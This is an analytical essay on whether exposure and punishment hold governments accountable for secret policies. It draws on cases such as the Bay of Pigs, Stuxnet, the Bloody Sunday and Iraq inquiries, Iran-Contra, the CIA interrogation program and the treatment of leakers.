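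Spain in 2004 also met nearly every condition for punishment. Most of the victims lived in Spain, people could easily see who had made the false claim, and the Socialists offered a clear alternative by promising to bring the troops home from Iraq. The truth came out before the vote because police, journalists and foreign governments were investigating a public crime, whereas a secret program rarely has so many outsiders looking into it.

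### How often an exposed secret decided a vote

Of the five elections, only Spain's in 2004 could plausibly have gone the other way without the exposure, and even there the bombs and the war are enough to explain the result. None of the five removed a government mainly because of what it had secretly done to foreigners. A longer list would include a few more candidates, such as Spain's 1996 election, which the Socialists lost by about 290,000 votes after revelations about GAL, a secret group that had killed suspected ETA members, although corruption and high unemployment also hurt them. These are well-known cases in which the secret came out before a vote, so the share of all secret programs whose exposure changed an election, counting those exposed too late or never, is probably lower still.

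## What happens to secret policies when governments change

When voters remove a government, even over taxes or unemployment, the new leaders gain access to its secret files and can learn about programs unknown to the public. They did not start those programs, so exposure threatens them less, and they may gain by embarrassing a rival party. Bentham relied on this when he argued for rotation in office. As Sagar recounts, he thought that the more new members each legislature had, the less likely secrets were to be kept longer than necessary.

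But new leaders also have reasons to keep quiet. If they end a counterterrorism program and an attack follows, their opponents will blame them, whereas hardly anyone will blame them for continuing a secret program. An operation may already be under way, with people in danger and allies who expect it to continue. The new leaders may also want the power for themselves.

### Glennon's "double government"

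The law professor Michael Glennon offers a more pessimistic explanation in *National Security and Double Government* (2014). He argues that elected leaders hardly control security policy. He borrows the idea from Walter Bagehot, who wrote in 1867 that Britain's monarchy and House of Lords impressed the public while the cabinet and the House of Commons governed. In Glennon's version, Congress, the courts and even the president now impress the public, while several hundred officials at the top of the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement agencies make most of the key decisions. He calls these officials the Trumanite network, after Harry Truman, the president who set up the CIA and the National Security Council. He thinks they are responding quite openly to incentives built into the political system, rather than plotting.

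Glennon's main evidence is how little changed when Barack Obama, who had attacked many of George W. Bush's security policies, succeeded him in 2009. John Rizzo, the CIA's acting general counsel at the time, said that apart from the interrogation program, Obama's team "changed virtually nothing" in the agency's existing programs and operations. Glennon also names 16 senior security officials who served under both presidents, including Robert Gates as secretary of defense and Robert Mueller as head of the FBI.

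This shows continuity, but a president who agreed with the policies would have continued them too. Stronger evidence for Glennon comes from cases where officials got their way against a president's wishes or without his knowledge. In a 2013 *Washington Post* report that Glennon cites, officials said Obama had learned only that summer that the NSA was spying on the leaders of allied countries. The surveillance of Germany's Angela Merkel apparently dated from 2002. The officials had an obvious motive to protect Obama, but if they were telling the truth, he had been president for more than four years without knowing about a program he had inherited. James Jeffrey, Donald Trump's envoy for Syria, admitted in 2020 that his team had misled its own leaders about how many American troops remained there after Trump ordered a withdrawal.

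*Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government*, published by the University of Virginia's law school, accepts much of Glennon's account of official incentives but argues that presidents have ample control. It notes that the White House led recent changes of policy towards Iran, Israel and Cuba. The openings to Iran and Cuba both began with secret talks, so elected leaders can evidently run secret policies of their own.

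### The Bay of Pigs

In March 1960 Dwight Eisenhower approved a CIA program to overthrow Fidel Castro. The agency began by training Cuban exiles as guerrillas, but by the time its leaders briefed President-elect John F. Kennedy in November, it was planning to land a small army. Kennedy could not easily object, because during the campaign he had accused the government of doing too little for Castro's opponents. On 19 January 1961, his last full day in office, Eisenhower urged Kennedy to continue the effort and speed it up.

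The Bay of Pigs landing took place 87 days after Kennedy's inauguration. Allen Dulles, whom Kennedy had kept on as CIA director, warned him that cancelling the invasion would create a "disposal problem", because well over a thousand disappointed exiles would come home from their camps in Guatemala and tell everyone that he had lost his nerve. The risk of exposure, which should restrain a government, became an argument for going ahead.

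Kennedy did change the plan. In March he rejected a landing near the town of Trinidad as too conspicuous, and the CIA moved it to the Bay of Pigs within days. The new site made American involvement easier to deny, but it was far from the mountains where the exiles could have held out as guerrillas, with swamps in between. He also cancelled a second air strike on Castro's planes. The exiles landed on 17 April and lost within three days. More than 100 of them died, and Castro's forces captured nearly 1,200.

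Dulles later wrote, in notes he never published, that the planners had expected the president to authorize whatever was needed once the operation was in trouble. But Kennedy refused to send in American troops. Glennon's thesis therefore explains the plan's survival through the handover better than it explains this refusal. Kennedy publicly accepted responsibility, his Gallup approval rating rose to 83%, and he replaced Dulles within the year. He also continued secret action against Castro, approving a new program of sabotage in November.

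### Two programs that Bush passed to Obama

Shortly before Obama's inauguration, Bush privately urged him to preserve two secret programs, according to David Sanger of the *New York Times*, whose reporting Glennon relies on. One was Olympic Games, a cyber operation against Iran that Bush had begun in 2006. The United States and Israel had developed software that changed the speed of the centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz until they broke, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Both presidents wanted to delay Iran's nuclear program without a war.

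Obama kept and expanded the operation. In the summer of 2010 a programming error let the software spread to computers around the world, and the security researchers who found it named it Stuxnet. Obama asked his advisers whether to stop, and decided to continue. Officials told Sanger that the next attacks disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running, though outside experts disagreed about the damage. Sanger published the story in June 2012, about six years after the operation began, and neither government has formally acknowledged it.

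The other program was the CIA's drone strikes in Pakistan, which began in 2004. Obama's first strikes came three days after he took office. By September 2012 he had authorized 283, six times as many as Bush had in eight years, according to figures Glennon cites. But Obama had said during his campaign that he would attack terrorist leaders in Pakistan if its government would not, so voters had some notice of the policy, though not of its scale.

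Sanger describes Obama regularly reviewing the cyber operation with his advisers and authorizing its next steps, and other reporters found that he personally approved many of the drone targets. If these accounts are right, the president controlled the programs and chose to keep them. The accounts support the prediction that secret policies outlast a change of government, but not Glennon's view that officials are the reason they do.

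### The reversals of 2009

On 22 January 2009, two days after his inauguration, Obama ordered the CIA to close its secret prisons and limited interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual. In April he overruled the network Glennon describes and released four Justice Department memos that had approved the CIA's interrogation methods, including waterboarding. His CIA director, Leon Panetta, had argued against releasing them in full, and four former directors had lobbied the White House against the release.

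The reversals were less sweeping than they looked. Newspapers had revealed the prisons in 2005, Bush had acknowledged them in 2006, and the last prisoner had left CIA custody in 2008. The agency had last used waterboarding in 2003. The memos came out because the American Civil Liberties Union had sued for them, and Obama justified the release partly by saying the public already knew of most of the methods. A month later he changed his mind about releasing photographs of detainee abuse, saying their release could endanger American troops.

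Goldsmith defends the continuity that troubles Glennon. He argues that the presidency's many watchers had already forced Bush to change the policies Obama kept. The Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the Geneva Conventions protected al-Qaeda prisoners, and in 2008 that prisoners at Guantanamo could challenge their detention in court. Congress restricted interrogation in 2005, and in 2008 it passed a law on the wiretapping that Bush had begun without warrants. Obama, then a senator, voted for the law. If a policy has lost its worst features and the legislature has approved the rest, a new president may continue it because accountability has worked.

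This is convincing for detention, interrogation and the wiretapping that the press revealed in 2005. It is much less convincing for Olympic Games, which no court reviewed and the public could not debate. The collection of Americans' phone records falls between the two. Bush began it in 2001, and a secret court approved it from 2006, so one of Goldsmith's watchers had examined it before Obama took office. Obama continued it for more than four years without telling the public. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns against excessive secrecy, credits Snowden's leak with the public outcry and legal reform that followed. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

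### Control of a predecessor's papers

New leaders can expose an earlier government's secret policies only if they find out about them. By convention, British ministers generally may not see papers that record an earlier government's deliberations or the advice it received, if that government was from another party. Officials who served both governments therefore have considerable influence over what the new ministers learn.

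American presidents used to own their papers. Richard Nixon's agreement with the government would eventually have allowed the destruction of his White House tapes, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) recounts. Congress blocked the agreement, and in 1978 it passed the Presidential Records Act, which made the papers of later presidents public property. The public generally has no access for five years after a president leaves office, and the president can restrict some categories for 12 years. But a sitting president may see a predecessor's papers at any time if official business requires it. John Bellinger, a lawyer on George W. Bush's National Security Council, told KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) that he and his colleagues sometimes asked for Bill Clinton's papers. He said such papers are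 often the only record of what a president and a foreign leader told each other.

The rules for releasing these papers have changed with the president. According to the American Historical Association (2002), Bush's Executive Order 13233 of November 2001, which Sagar criticized, in effect required both the former and the sitting president to agree before some kinds of papers were released. Obama revoked the order on his first full day in office. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13489* (2009), a former president could still ask to withhold papers, but the head of the National Archives decided, subject to any instructions from the sitting president. This left only the sitting president with a veto. A sitting president can therefore expose a predecessor or, unless a court intervenes, usually protect one.

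On 1 April 2026 the Trump administration's Justice Department declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional and said that the president no longer had to comply with it. *Judge halts White House's rollback of presidential records-retention policies* (Polantz and Sneed, 2026) reports that new White House guidance did not mention the president's or vice president's own records. In May Judge John Bates ordered most White House staff, including National Security Council staff, to preserve their records. His order does not cover Trump or Vice President JD Vance, according to CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*. The government appealed, and *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the appeal judges questioned its lawyer hard at a hearing in October. If the government wins, presidents could decide how much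 of their record their successors see.

Little is publicly known yet about the covert programs that passed from Joe Biden to Trump in January 2025. The material Trump's officials have released about earlier governments shows why Sagar worried about partisan disclosure. In July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, declassified documents on how Obama's officials had assessed Russian interference in the 2016 election, and accused those officials of a conspiracy. A bipartisan Senate report had endorsed their assessment in 2020. The Justice Department has also tried to release recordings of Biden talking to his ghostwriter, but an appeals court temporarily blocked the release in July 2026 (Deese, 2026, *Appeals court temporarily blocks release of Biden-Hur interview tapes*). Neither case exposed a secret program that was still running.

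### Which secret policies turnover has changed

The table compares seven programs at the moment when one president handed them to another.

| Program | What the public knew | What the new president's government did |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Cuba, 1961 | Newspapers had reported the training camps | Changed the plan and went ahead |
| CIA prisons and interrogation, 2009 | Main facts | Ended them |
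| Drone strikes in Pakistan, 2009 | Press reports, no official account | Expanded them |
| Cyber operation against Iran, 2009 | Almost nothing | Expanded it |
| Collection of phone records, 2009 | Unconfirmed reports | Continued it until after a leak |
| CIA plan for teams to kill al-Qaeda leaders, 2009 | Nothing | Ended it and told Congress |
| Arms for Syrian rebels, 2017 | Widely reported | Ended it |

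New presidents mostly ended programs that the public already knew about. Candidates cannot promise to end a policy they have never heard of, so their supporters have no promise to hold them to. Obama had promised to end torture, but he could hardly have promised to end Olympic Games, the secret cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program. Public knowledge did not guarantee that a program would end, however. Obama expanded the drone strikes, which he thought were effective.

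The CIA's plan for kill teams is an important exception, because a change of government ended it while it was still a deep secret. The agency had kept the plan from Congress for nearly eight years, reportedly on the orders of Bush's vice president, Dick Cheney. Panetta cancelled it in June 2009 and told the congressional intelligence committees the next day. But he had been director for four months before his staff told him about it, and officials said the teams had never carried out a mission, so he gave up little by ending it. New governments may have ended other secret programs that never came to light, in which case the table understates the effect of turnover.

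A change of government can also make secret policy more aggressive. Harry Truman's government had declined to join Britain in overthrowing Mossadegh, but Eisenhower approved the coup within six months of taking office. Because the proposal was secret, the public had no say in either decision.

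## Official inquiries after the event

The public has good reason to suspect a new government's motives when it publishes its predecessor's secrets. An official inquiry instead gives the files to someone outside the government, who questions witnesses and publishes a report. Supporters argue that inquiries establish facts that no newspaper or court could. Critics argue that governments use them to postpone judgment until everyone responsible has left office. Britain is a good place to test both claims because it holds many inquiries, and researchers have tracked how long they take and what follows.

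### How a British inquiry works

A minister decides whether to hold an inquiry, chooses its chair and sets its terms of reference, the questions it has to answer. *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025), a study for the Institute for Government think tank, found that ministers have considerable leeway in these decisions and sometimes leave the terms vague to limit their political risk. Judges or former judges have chaired 64% of the inquiries launched since 1990.

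If the minister uses the Inquiries Act 2005, the chair can compel witnesses to testify and organizations to hand over documents. Other inquiries depend on cooperation. Neither kind can find anyone guilty of a crime or liable for damages. The chair must warn people the report will criticize and consider their replies, which can add many months.

Ministers can restrict public access to an official inquiry's hearings and withhold material from its published report. House of Lords committees asked the government in 2014 and again in 2024 to give up most of this control. The Cabinet Office's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) refused, saying that ministers are best placed to judge what is sensitive and that they rarely withhold anything. The committees would still have let ministers withhold material in national security cases, so the change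 would have revealed little about secret programs.

An agency under investigation can also slow the inquiry. In 2015 the government set up an inquiry into undercover policing, including decades of police spying on political campaigners. The inquiry did not hold a public hearing until November 2020. McKee and colleagues attribute much of the delay to disagreements with the Metropolitan Police over disclosure.

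Ministers can also abandon an inquiry. In 2010 David Cameron announced one into whether British intelligence officers had been complicit in other countries' mistreatment of prisoners after September 2001. The government closed it in January 2012, before it had heard any witnesses, because police had begun to investigate new allegations. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee took over, but reported in 2018 that the government would not let it question most of the officers it wanted to hear from. In 2019 ministers decided against another inquiry.

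An inquiry normally ceases to exist once it has reported. The government does not have to act on its recommendations or explain why it rejects them, as the Lords committee complained in remarks quoted by Local Government Lawyer. *Aftermath of public inquiries "being neglected", warns Institute for Government* (Kirkaldy, 2017) reports that parliamentary select committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries held since 1990. The Lords committee proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to track what governments do with recommendations, and the government replied that this was for Parliament to decide.

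### Length, cost and results

Completed inquiries launched since 1990 took just over three years on average, according to the Institute for Government's *Public inquiries*. Those with legal powers took about twice as long as those without. Inquiries have also become slower. Those that finished in the five years before February 2025 took nearly five years on average, by the Cabinet Office's count. The average cost of an inquiry rose from £8.2 million between 2005 and 2014 to £69.4 million over the following decade.

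A British parliament can last at most five years, so many inquiries outlast the government that set them up. The inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire took seven years, during which Britain had five prime ministers. McKee and colleagues observe that the ministers who start an inquiry are rarely still in post to carry out its recommendations. This turnover may help a new government accept criticism of an old one, but it also means that nobody in office has promised to act.

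The best available figure on the results of inquiries comes from one into the deaths of babies at a hospital in Chester. Its staff examined 29 earlier inquiries and found that the authorities had adopted 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations, or about 22%. This is a rough guide, because some recommendations matter far more than others and a government may have good reasons to reject one. The Institute for Government's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change* credits some inquiries with major changes, including strict gun laws after the 1996 Dunblane school shooting and safer offshore work after the Piper Alpha oil platform fire. But governments could tighten gun laws or safety rules without admitting that they had lied. An inquiry into a secret program often requires such an admission, and these general figures do not show how often governments make one.

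### Four inquiries into military action

| Subject | Events | Final report | Lag | Head of government at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloody Sunday, Northern Ireland | January 1972 | June 2010 | 38 years | Died in 2005 |
| British invasion of Iraq | March 2003 | July 2016 | 13 years | Left office in 2007 |
| Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica | July 1995 | April 2002 | 7 years | Still in office |
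| Australian special forces in Afghanistan | mostly 2009–2013 | November 2020 | 7 to 11 years | Out of office by 2013 |

On 30 January 1972, known as Bloody Sunday, British paratroopers shot 13 people dead at a civil rights march in Londonderry, and another of the wounded died later. Edward Heath's government appointed the country's most senior judge, Lord Widgery, to investigate. Heath reminded him at the outset that Britain was fighting a propaganda war as well as a military one. Widgery reported within 11 weeks. He accepted that the soldiers had come under fire first and largely cleared them, though he thought some of their shooting had "bordered on the reckless". He also strongly suspected that some of the dead had been handling weapons or bombs.

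The victims' families campaigned for 26 years before Tony Blair set up a new inquiry in 1998, under another judge, Lord Saville. It heard more than 900 witnesses and took 12 years. Saville found that none of the people shot had posed a threat that justified shooting them, and that many soldiers had knowingly given false accounts. Cameron apologized in Parliament the day the report was published. People in Londonderry had been saying much the same since 1972, so Saville's main achievement was to make the state accept it. By then Heath and Widgery were both dead. In October 2025 a judge acquitted the only soldier ever tried for the killings. The case depended on statements that two of his comrades had made in 1972, and the defence could not cross-examine either man.

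Gordon Brown announced the Iraq inquiry in June 2009, six years after the invasion and two years after Blair, who had taken Britain into the war, left office. Its chair, John Chilcot, was a retired civil servant with no power to compel witnesses. He spent years negotiating with the government over how much of Blair's notes to George W. Bush he could publish. He finally published the notes, but not Bush's replies. Blair had promised Bush "I will be with you, whatever" in a note written eight months before the war.

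Chilcot concluded that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, and that Blair had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. Under the 20-year rule, the notes from 2002 were not due for release until 2022, and ministers could have withheld them for longer. The inquiry therefore gave the public reliable evidence at least six years early. But voters had not seen this evidence when they re-elected Blair in 2005, and he suffered no formal penalty when it came out.

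The Dutch inquiry is the only one of the four that brought down a government. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, a United Nations safe area guarded by Dutch troops, and murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. In 1996 the Dutch government asked a state-funded institute of historians to investigate. The institute reported on 10 April 2002 that the government had sent lightly armed soldiers on an ill-conceived and practically impossible mission, and that army leaders had later kept information from their minister. Six days later Prime Minister Wim Kok and his whole cabinet resigned. Kok had led the government in 1995, so this was a rare case of a leader accepting responsibility while still in power. But the sanction was mostly symbolic, because an election was due within a month and he had already decided to retire.

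The Australian army asked for an inquiry in 2016, after a sociologist studying its special forces heard accounts of unlawful killings. Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve general, interviewed more than 400 witnesses. He found credible information that 25 soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 Afghans or helped to do so, and that none of the killings happened in the heat of battle. Some soldiers had planted weapons or radios on the bodies to make the dead look like fighters, which deceived the officers who reviewed the killings at the time. Brereton could make soldiers answer questions even if they incriminated themselves, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against them. Investigators therefore had to build each case again from other evidence, and they did not charge anyone with murder until March 2023.

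The four cases strongly support the claim that inquiries establish the truth. Reporters could not have made Australian soldiers testify, and they would have needed a leak to publish Blair's letters. The charge that inquiries cause delay is also largely fair, but they caused only part of it. Saville's inquiry took up about a third of the delay after Bloody Sunday, and the rest passed before any government would reopen the matter. The inquiry took up about half of the delay over Iraq and about four-fifths over Srebrenica.

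Faster inquiries would not necessarily solve the problem. Widgery reported while Heath and the commanders were still in office and could have faced consequences, but this also gave them a strong interest in his findings. An inquiry early enough to punish those responsible usually depends on them to appoint its chair, set its terms and supply its papers. By the time a government has no stake in the findings, the people who had one have often retired or died.

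### The leak that a court kept secret

No inquiry can begin while the public does not know there is anything to investigate, and a British court order kept one data leak secret for nearly two years. In February 2022 a defence official mistakenly emailed a spreadsheet with details of about 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of them because they had worked with British forces and feared the Taliban. The Ministry of Defence discovered the leak in August 2023, when part of the spreadsheet appeared on Facebook. On 1 September a judge banned everyone from reporting the leak or revealing that the ban existed.

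While this order was in force, ministers set up a secret scheme in April 2024 to bring some of the people on the list to Britain. The ministry later expected it to cost about £850 million. Several journalists knew of the leak but could not report it, and most members of Parliament knew nothing. In May 2024 Martin Chamberlain, the judge then reviewing the order, ruled that it should end, but the Court of Appeal kept it in force. Voters did not know of the leak or the scheme when Britain held a general election that July. The new defence secretary, John Healey, had received a confidential briefing while in opposition, and his government kept the order for another year.

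Healey then asked a retired intelligence official, Paul Rimmer, to reassess the danger. Rimmer concluded in June 2025 that the Taliban were unlikely to target people merely because their names were on the list, and that the government's response might have made the list seem more valuable. Chamberlain lifted the order on 15 July 2025 and said it had created a "scrutiny vacuum". In September the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reported that the ministry could not work out exactly what it had spent on the scheme. In November the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee doubted that the ministry had done enough to prevent another leak.

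The judges imposed the order because they believed that publicity might get people killed. Chamberlain kept testing the government's case in private and tried to end the ban 14 months before it was lifted. But the secrecy prevented outside experts from challenging the government's estimate of the danger, and Afghans on the list could not take precautions against the leak because they did not know about it.

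### A legal duty of candour

Britain may soon make it a crime for officials to obstruct an inquiry by withholding what they know. The proposal grew out of the Hillsborough disaster of 1989, in which a crush at a football stadium killed 97 Liverpool supporters. Police altered witness statements and blamed the fans, and an independent panel did not expose the cover-up until 2012. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, would require officials to tell an inquiry or inquest if they have relevant information and to assist it fully. An official who intentionally or recklessly impeded an investigation by failing to do so could go to prison for up to two years.

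The main dispute was over how the Hillsborough Law's duty of candour should apply to the intelligence services. MI5 had given the inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena attack an inaccurate picture of its intelligence on the suicide bomber, and victims' families wanted the duty to cover every officer. In January 2026 the government proposed extending it to individual officers, subject to approval by the head of their service. The Independent's *Hillsborough Law amendment pulled amid fears over opt-out for spies* reports that the government withdrew the proposal after campaigners objected that intelligence chiefs could decide what to disclose.

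The compromise reached in July removes the chiefs' veto but still sends all secret information through them. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), an intelligence officer who has secret information an inquiry needs would give it to the head of the service, who would have to pass it on. There are two exceptions. The service may apply for legal restrictions on disclosure, in which case the inquiry would see as much as it needed to decide the application. Or someone may ask a minister to replace the investigation with an inquiry under the 2005 act, in which ministers have powers to withhold material. Other departments that hold secret intelligence would alert the service that supplied it, which would then have to notify the inquiry.

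This is a real improvement, because a service chief who hid evidence would risk prosecution. But an inquiry would still depend on the chief to pass on what officers reported, and might not know if something was missing. The Irish Times' *Hillsborough law on transparency in public office unanimously backed by UK MPs* (2026) reports that MPs backed the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026. The House of Lords debated it in September, and it had not become law by late October, when PoliticsHome's *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026) appeared. If the bill passes, the duty will apply only where an inquiry or another official investigation already exists, and ministers will still decide whether to hold a public inquiry.

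## Exposure without punishment

An inquiry can name the officials responsible for a secret abuse, but it cannot punish them. If prosecutors, courts and voters do not punish them either, exposure may do little to deter the next official. Fear of punishment will stop a self-interested official only if

q × s × C > G

where G is what he would gain from the abuse, q is the chance that it comes out while this still matters to him, s is the chance that someone then punishes him, and C is what the punishment would cost him. The chances that count are the ones he believes in, which may differ from the true ones.

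If q is 0.8 and s is 0.05, their product is 0.04, so C must be more than 25 times G to deter the official. Making exposure certain would lower that threshold only to 20 times G, whereas raising s to 0.5 instead would lower it to 2.5 times G. Better leaks and faster archives therefore add little deterrence when officials are rarely at risk of punishment. G may also be very large for an official who thinks he is preventing a terrorist attack, while C is limited because he can lose no more than his career and his life.

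### Iran-Contra

Congress barred military aid to the Nicaraguan rebels, the contras, from October 1984 to October 1986, so the officials who secretly helped them may have broken the law (Walsh, 1993, *Executive Summary, Final Report of the Independent Counsel for Iran/Contra Matters*). A panel of judges appointed Lawrence Walsh as independent prosecutor in December 1986. He spent seven years and $40 million on the case, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). He charged 14 people, and 11 of them pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. The table sorts the outcomes in the Office of Independent Counsel's *Summary of Prosecutions* by whether the defendant held government office during the affair.

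| Outcome | Officials | Private citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction, then a pardon | 4 | 0 |
| Pardon before trial | 2 | 0 |
| Conviction overturned on appeal | 2 | 0 |
| Case dismissed over classified evidence | 1 | 0 |
| Conviction stood, with no pardon | 0 | 5 |

Only Thomas Clines, a retired CIA officer turned businessman, went to prison, serving a 16-month sentence for tax offences. The officials who pleaded guilty received probation, community service and, in one case, a $20,000 fine.

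The two overturned convictions were those of Oliver North, who ran much of the operation from the White House, and John Poindexter, the national security adviser. Congress had wanted their story quickly, so it made them testify in 1987 on the promise that prosecutors would not use their answers. Appeal judges then ruled that this testimony might have influenced witnesses at the trials. Congress had exposed the affair sooner, but its decision led to the loss of the two most important convictions. In a third case, against the CIA station chief Joseph Fernandez, the judge dismissed the charges because the attorney general refused to release classified information that the judge considered relevant to the defence.

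George H. W. Bush pardoned the other six officials on 24 December 1992, seven weeks after losing the election. One of them, the former defense secretary Caspar Weinberger, was due to stand trial 12 days later, and the trial might have produced more evidence about Bush's part. Bush (1992) appealed to "honor, decency and fairness" and argued that voters rather than courts should settle such disputes, but neither he nor Reagan would face the voters again. Walsh called the pardons a "grave disservice" to the country, according to the National Security Archive.

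Lying to Congress about a secret program, or withholding information about it, is a serious offence because a congressional committee can do nothing about an operation if officials can safely deny that it exists. Most of the officials Walsh convicted had done one or the other, and some observers therefore thought the convictions trivial.

### The CIA's interrogation program

Before the CIA began its harshest interrogations, its lawyers drafted a letter asking the attorney general to promise that nobody would be prosecuted for them. In the draft, which the CIA (2016) later released, they conceded that some of the methods "normally would appear to be prohibited" by the law against torture. The draft dates from July 2002, according to The Hill's *CIA considered requesting advance immunity for enhanced interrogations*. The head of the Justice Department's criminal division refused to give such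 a promise. But on 1 August the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on what the law allows, concluded in secret memos that the methods were legal. The agency evidently thought s was high enough to worry about, and it lowered s before the interrogations began.

Newspapers began publishing parts of the story in December 2002. In November 2005, a week after the *Washington Post* revealed the secret prisons, the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations. John Durham, a federal prosecutor, began investigating the destruction in 2008, and the Department of Justice announced in 2010 that he would not bring charges for it.

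Eric Holder, Obama's attorney general, had meanwhile asked Durham to look into the interrogations themselves. Holder ruled out prosecuting anyone who had followed the legal memos in good faith, so Durham looked mainly for interrogators who had gone beyond what the memos allowed. Durham examined possible CIA involvement with 101 detainees, some of whom turned out never to have been in the agency's custody, and fully investigated two deaths. In August 2012 he closed both cases because he did not have enough admissible evidence to convict anyone. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Attorney General Eric Holder on Closure of Investigation* said that closing the cases did not resolve whether the conduct had been proper.

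In December 2014 Dianne Feinstein, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, released a summary of the committee's five-and-a-half-year, 6,700-page study of the CIA's detention and interrogation program (Congressional Record, *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, 2014). The study found that interrogators had used unauthorized methods and that the agency had rarely held them accountable. RFE/RL reports that the CIA had put an inexperienced junior officer in charge of a prison where a man died in 2002, partly naked and chained to a concrete floor. Human Rights Watch (2014) argued that officials had known the program was illegal and called for prosecutions, but none followed.

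A few people did go to prison for abusing detainees elsewhere, including David Passaro, a CIA contractor who beat an Afghan prisoner at an army base in 2003, and several guards at Abu Ghraib. None of them was senior or had a Justice Department memo approving what they did.

### Algeria and the GAL

French soldiers tortured many prisoners during Algeria's war of independence, from 1954 to 1962. French newspapers described the torture as early as 1955. In 1957 General Jacques de Bollardière publicly objected to the army's methods, and he spent 60 days confined in a fortress for doing so. In February 1958 Henri Alleg, a newspaper editor, published *La Question*, an account of his own torture by paratroopers. Tens of thousands of people bought it before the government seized the remaining copies.

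In March 1962, days after the ceasefire, the government granted an amnesty for offences committed in operations against the rebels, and parliament widened it later in the decade. The government also granted an amnesty to Algerian fighters, and its defenders could argue that peace required both sides to give up prosecutions. But for French officers, s fell to zero even though their actions were widely known. General Paul Aussaresses admitted in a 2001 memoir that he had tortured and killed prisoners. Prosecutors could not charge him with those crimes, but a court fined him €7,500 for justifying war crimes in print.

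Spain went further and imprisoned a former minister. Between 1983 and 1987 the GAL, death squads that interior ministry officials organized and paid from secret funds, killed 27 people, several of whom had nothing to do with ETA. Its members also kidnapped a salesman, Segundo Marey, whom they had mistaken for an ETA leader. In July 1998, nearly 15 years after the kidnapping, the Supreme Court sentenced José Barrionuevo, who had been interior minister at the time, to ten years in prison. He entered prison in September and left in December, after the government cut his sentence by two-thirds. That government belonged to the Popular Party, which had used the GAL scandal against Barrionuevo's Socialists, so even political enemies may be reluctant to keep a former minister in jail.

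### How leakers fare

Leakers who expose abuses often fare worse than the officials they expose. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, publicly confirmed in 2007 that the agency had used waterboarding. In January 2013, five months after Durham closed his last investigation, a judge sentenced Kiriakou to 30 months in prison for giving a reporter the name of a covert officer. That offence was separate from his comments on waterboarding, but people still disagree about whether prosecutors were retaliating for them.

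James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee in March 2013 that the NSA did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. Snowden's documents contradicted him in June. Prosecutors charged Snowden within weeks but never charged Clapper, who said he had made a mistake. Chelsea Manning, an army analyst who gave a huge collection of files to WikiLeaks, was sentenced to 35 years, far longer than any earlier sentence for leaking to the press, though Obama later commuted it to about seven. Benkler (2014), in *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers*, counted 16 leak and whistleblowing cases in the preceding decade. He thought that in 12 to 14 of them the insider was objecting to a systemic problem.

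Leaking is also easier to prosecute than most abuses. A prosecutor only has to show that someone passed on a secret document without permission, whereas an interrogator can say that his superiors and their lawyers approved what he did. Pozen found that senior officials who disclose secrets are safer from prosecution. In March 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, posted the timing of air strikes on Yemen in a group chat that accidentally included a journalist, and the Justice Department did not charge him. Harsh sentences also reduce q by discouraging other leakers, so officials have less to fear at both stages.

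Benkler proposes that Congress give leakers a new defence in court. Leakers would have to show that they reasonably believed the leak revealed a serious violation of law or a serious systemic failure, tried to avoid causing greater harm, and chose an outlet likely to inform the public. One objection is that a junior analyst may badly misjudge what a document would reveal to an enemy. Benkler answers that most of the deterrent would remain, since a leaker could never be sure the defence would succeed. The defence would also require a judge to consider whether the exposed program was legal or abusive, which no criminal court ever did for the methods that the CIA's memos allowed.

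### Legal shields

John Rizzo, the CIA lawyer, called the interrogation memos a "golden shield". Goldsmith, who withdrew one of them while running the Office of Legal Counsel in 2004, explains in Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department’s Golden Shield* why they still protected people after Obama took office. The office interprets the law for the executive branch on the president's behalf. Courts consider it unfair to convict someone who reasonably relied on official advice that an act was legal. An attorney general who ignored his predecessor's memos would also make his own worthless. Without some such protection, officials might stop asking lawyers for advice. But the lawyers work for the president who wants the operation, and they can keep their reasoning secret.

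The second Trump administration has used such an opinion for its attacks on boats it accuses of smuggling drugs. By mid-November 2025, at least 19 strikes had killed 76 people, according to KSL's *DOJ drafts legal opinion backing immunity for US troops*. The Intercept (2025) reported that the Justice Department had written a classified opinion to protect service members "up and down the chain of command". Courthouse News' *ACLU presses DOJ to release boat strikes justification memo* (2025) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union sued to obtain it. Experts quoted in The Independent's *‘Just following orders’* doubt it would protect troops if a later administration or a judge found the strikes illegal. Goldsmith also thinks the next Democratic administration may not honour it, but he expects convictions to be difficult even then.

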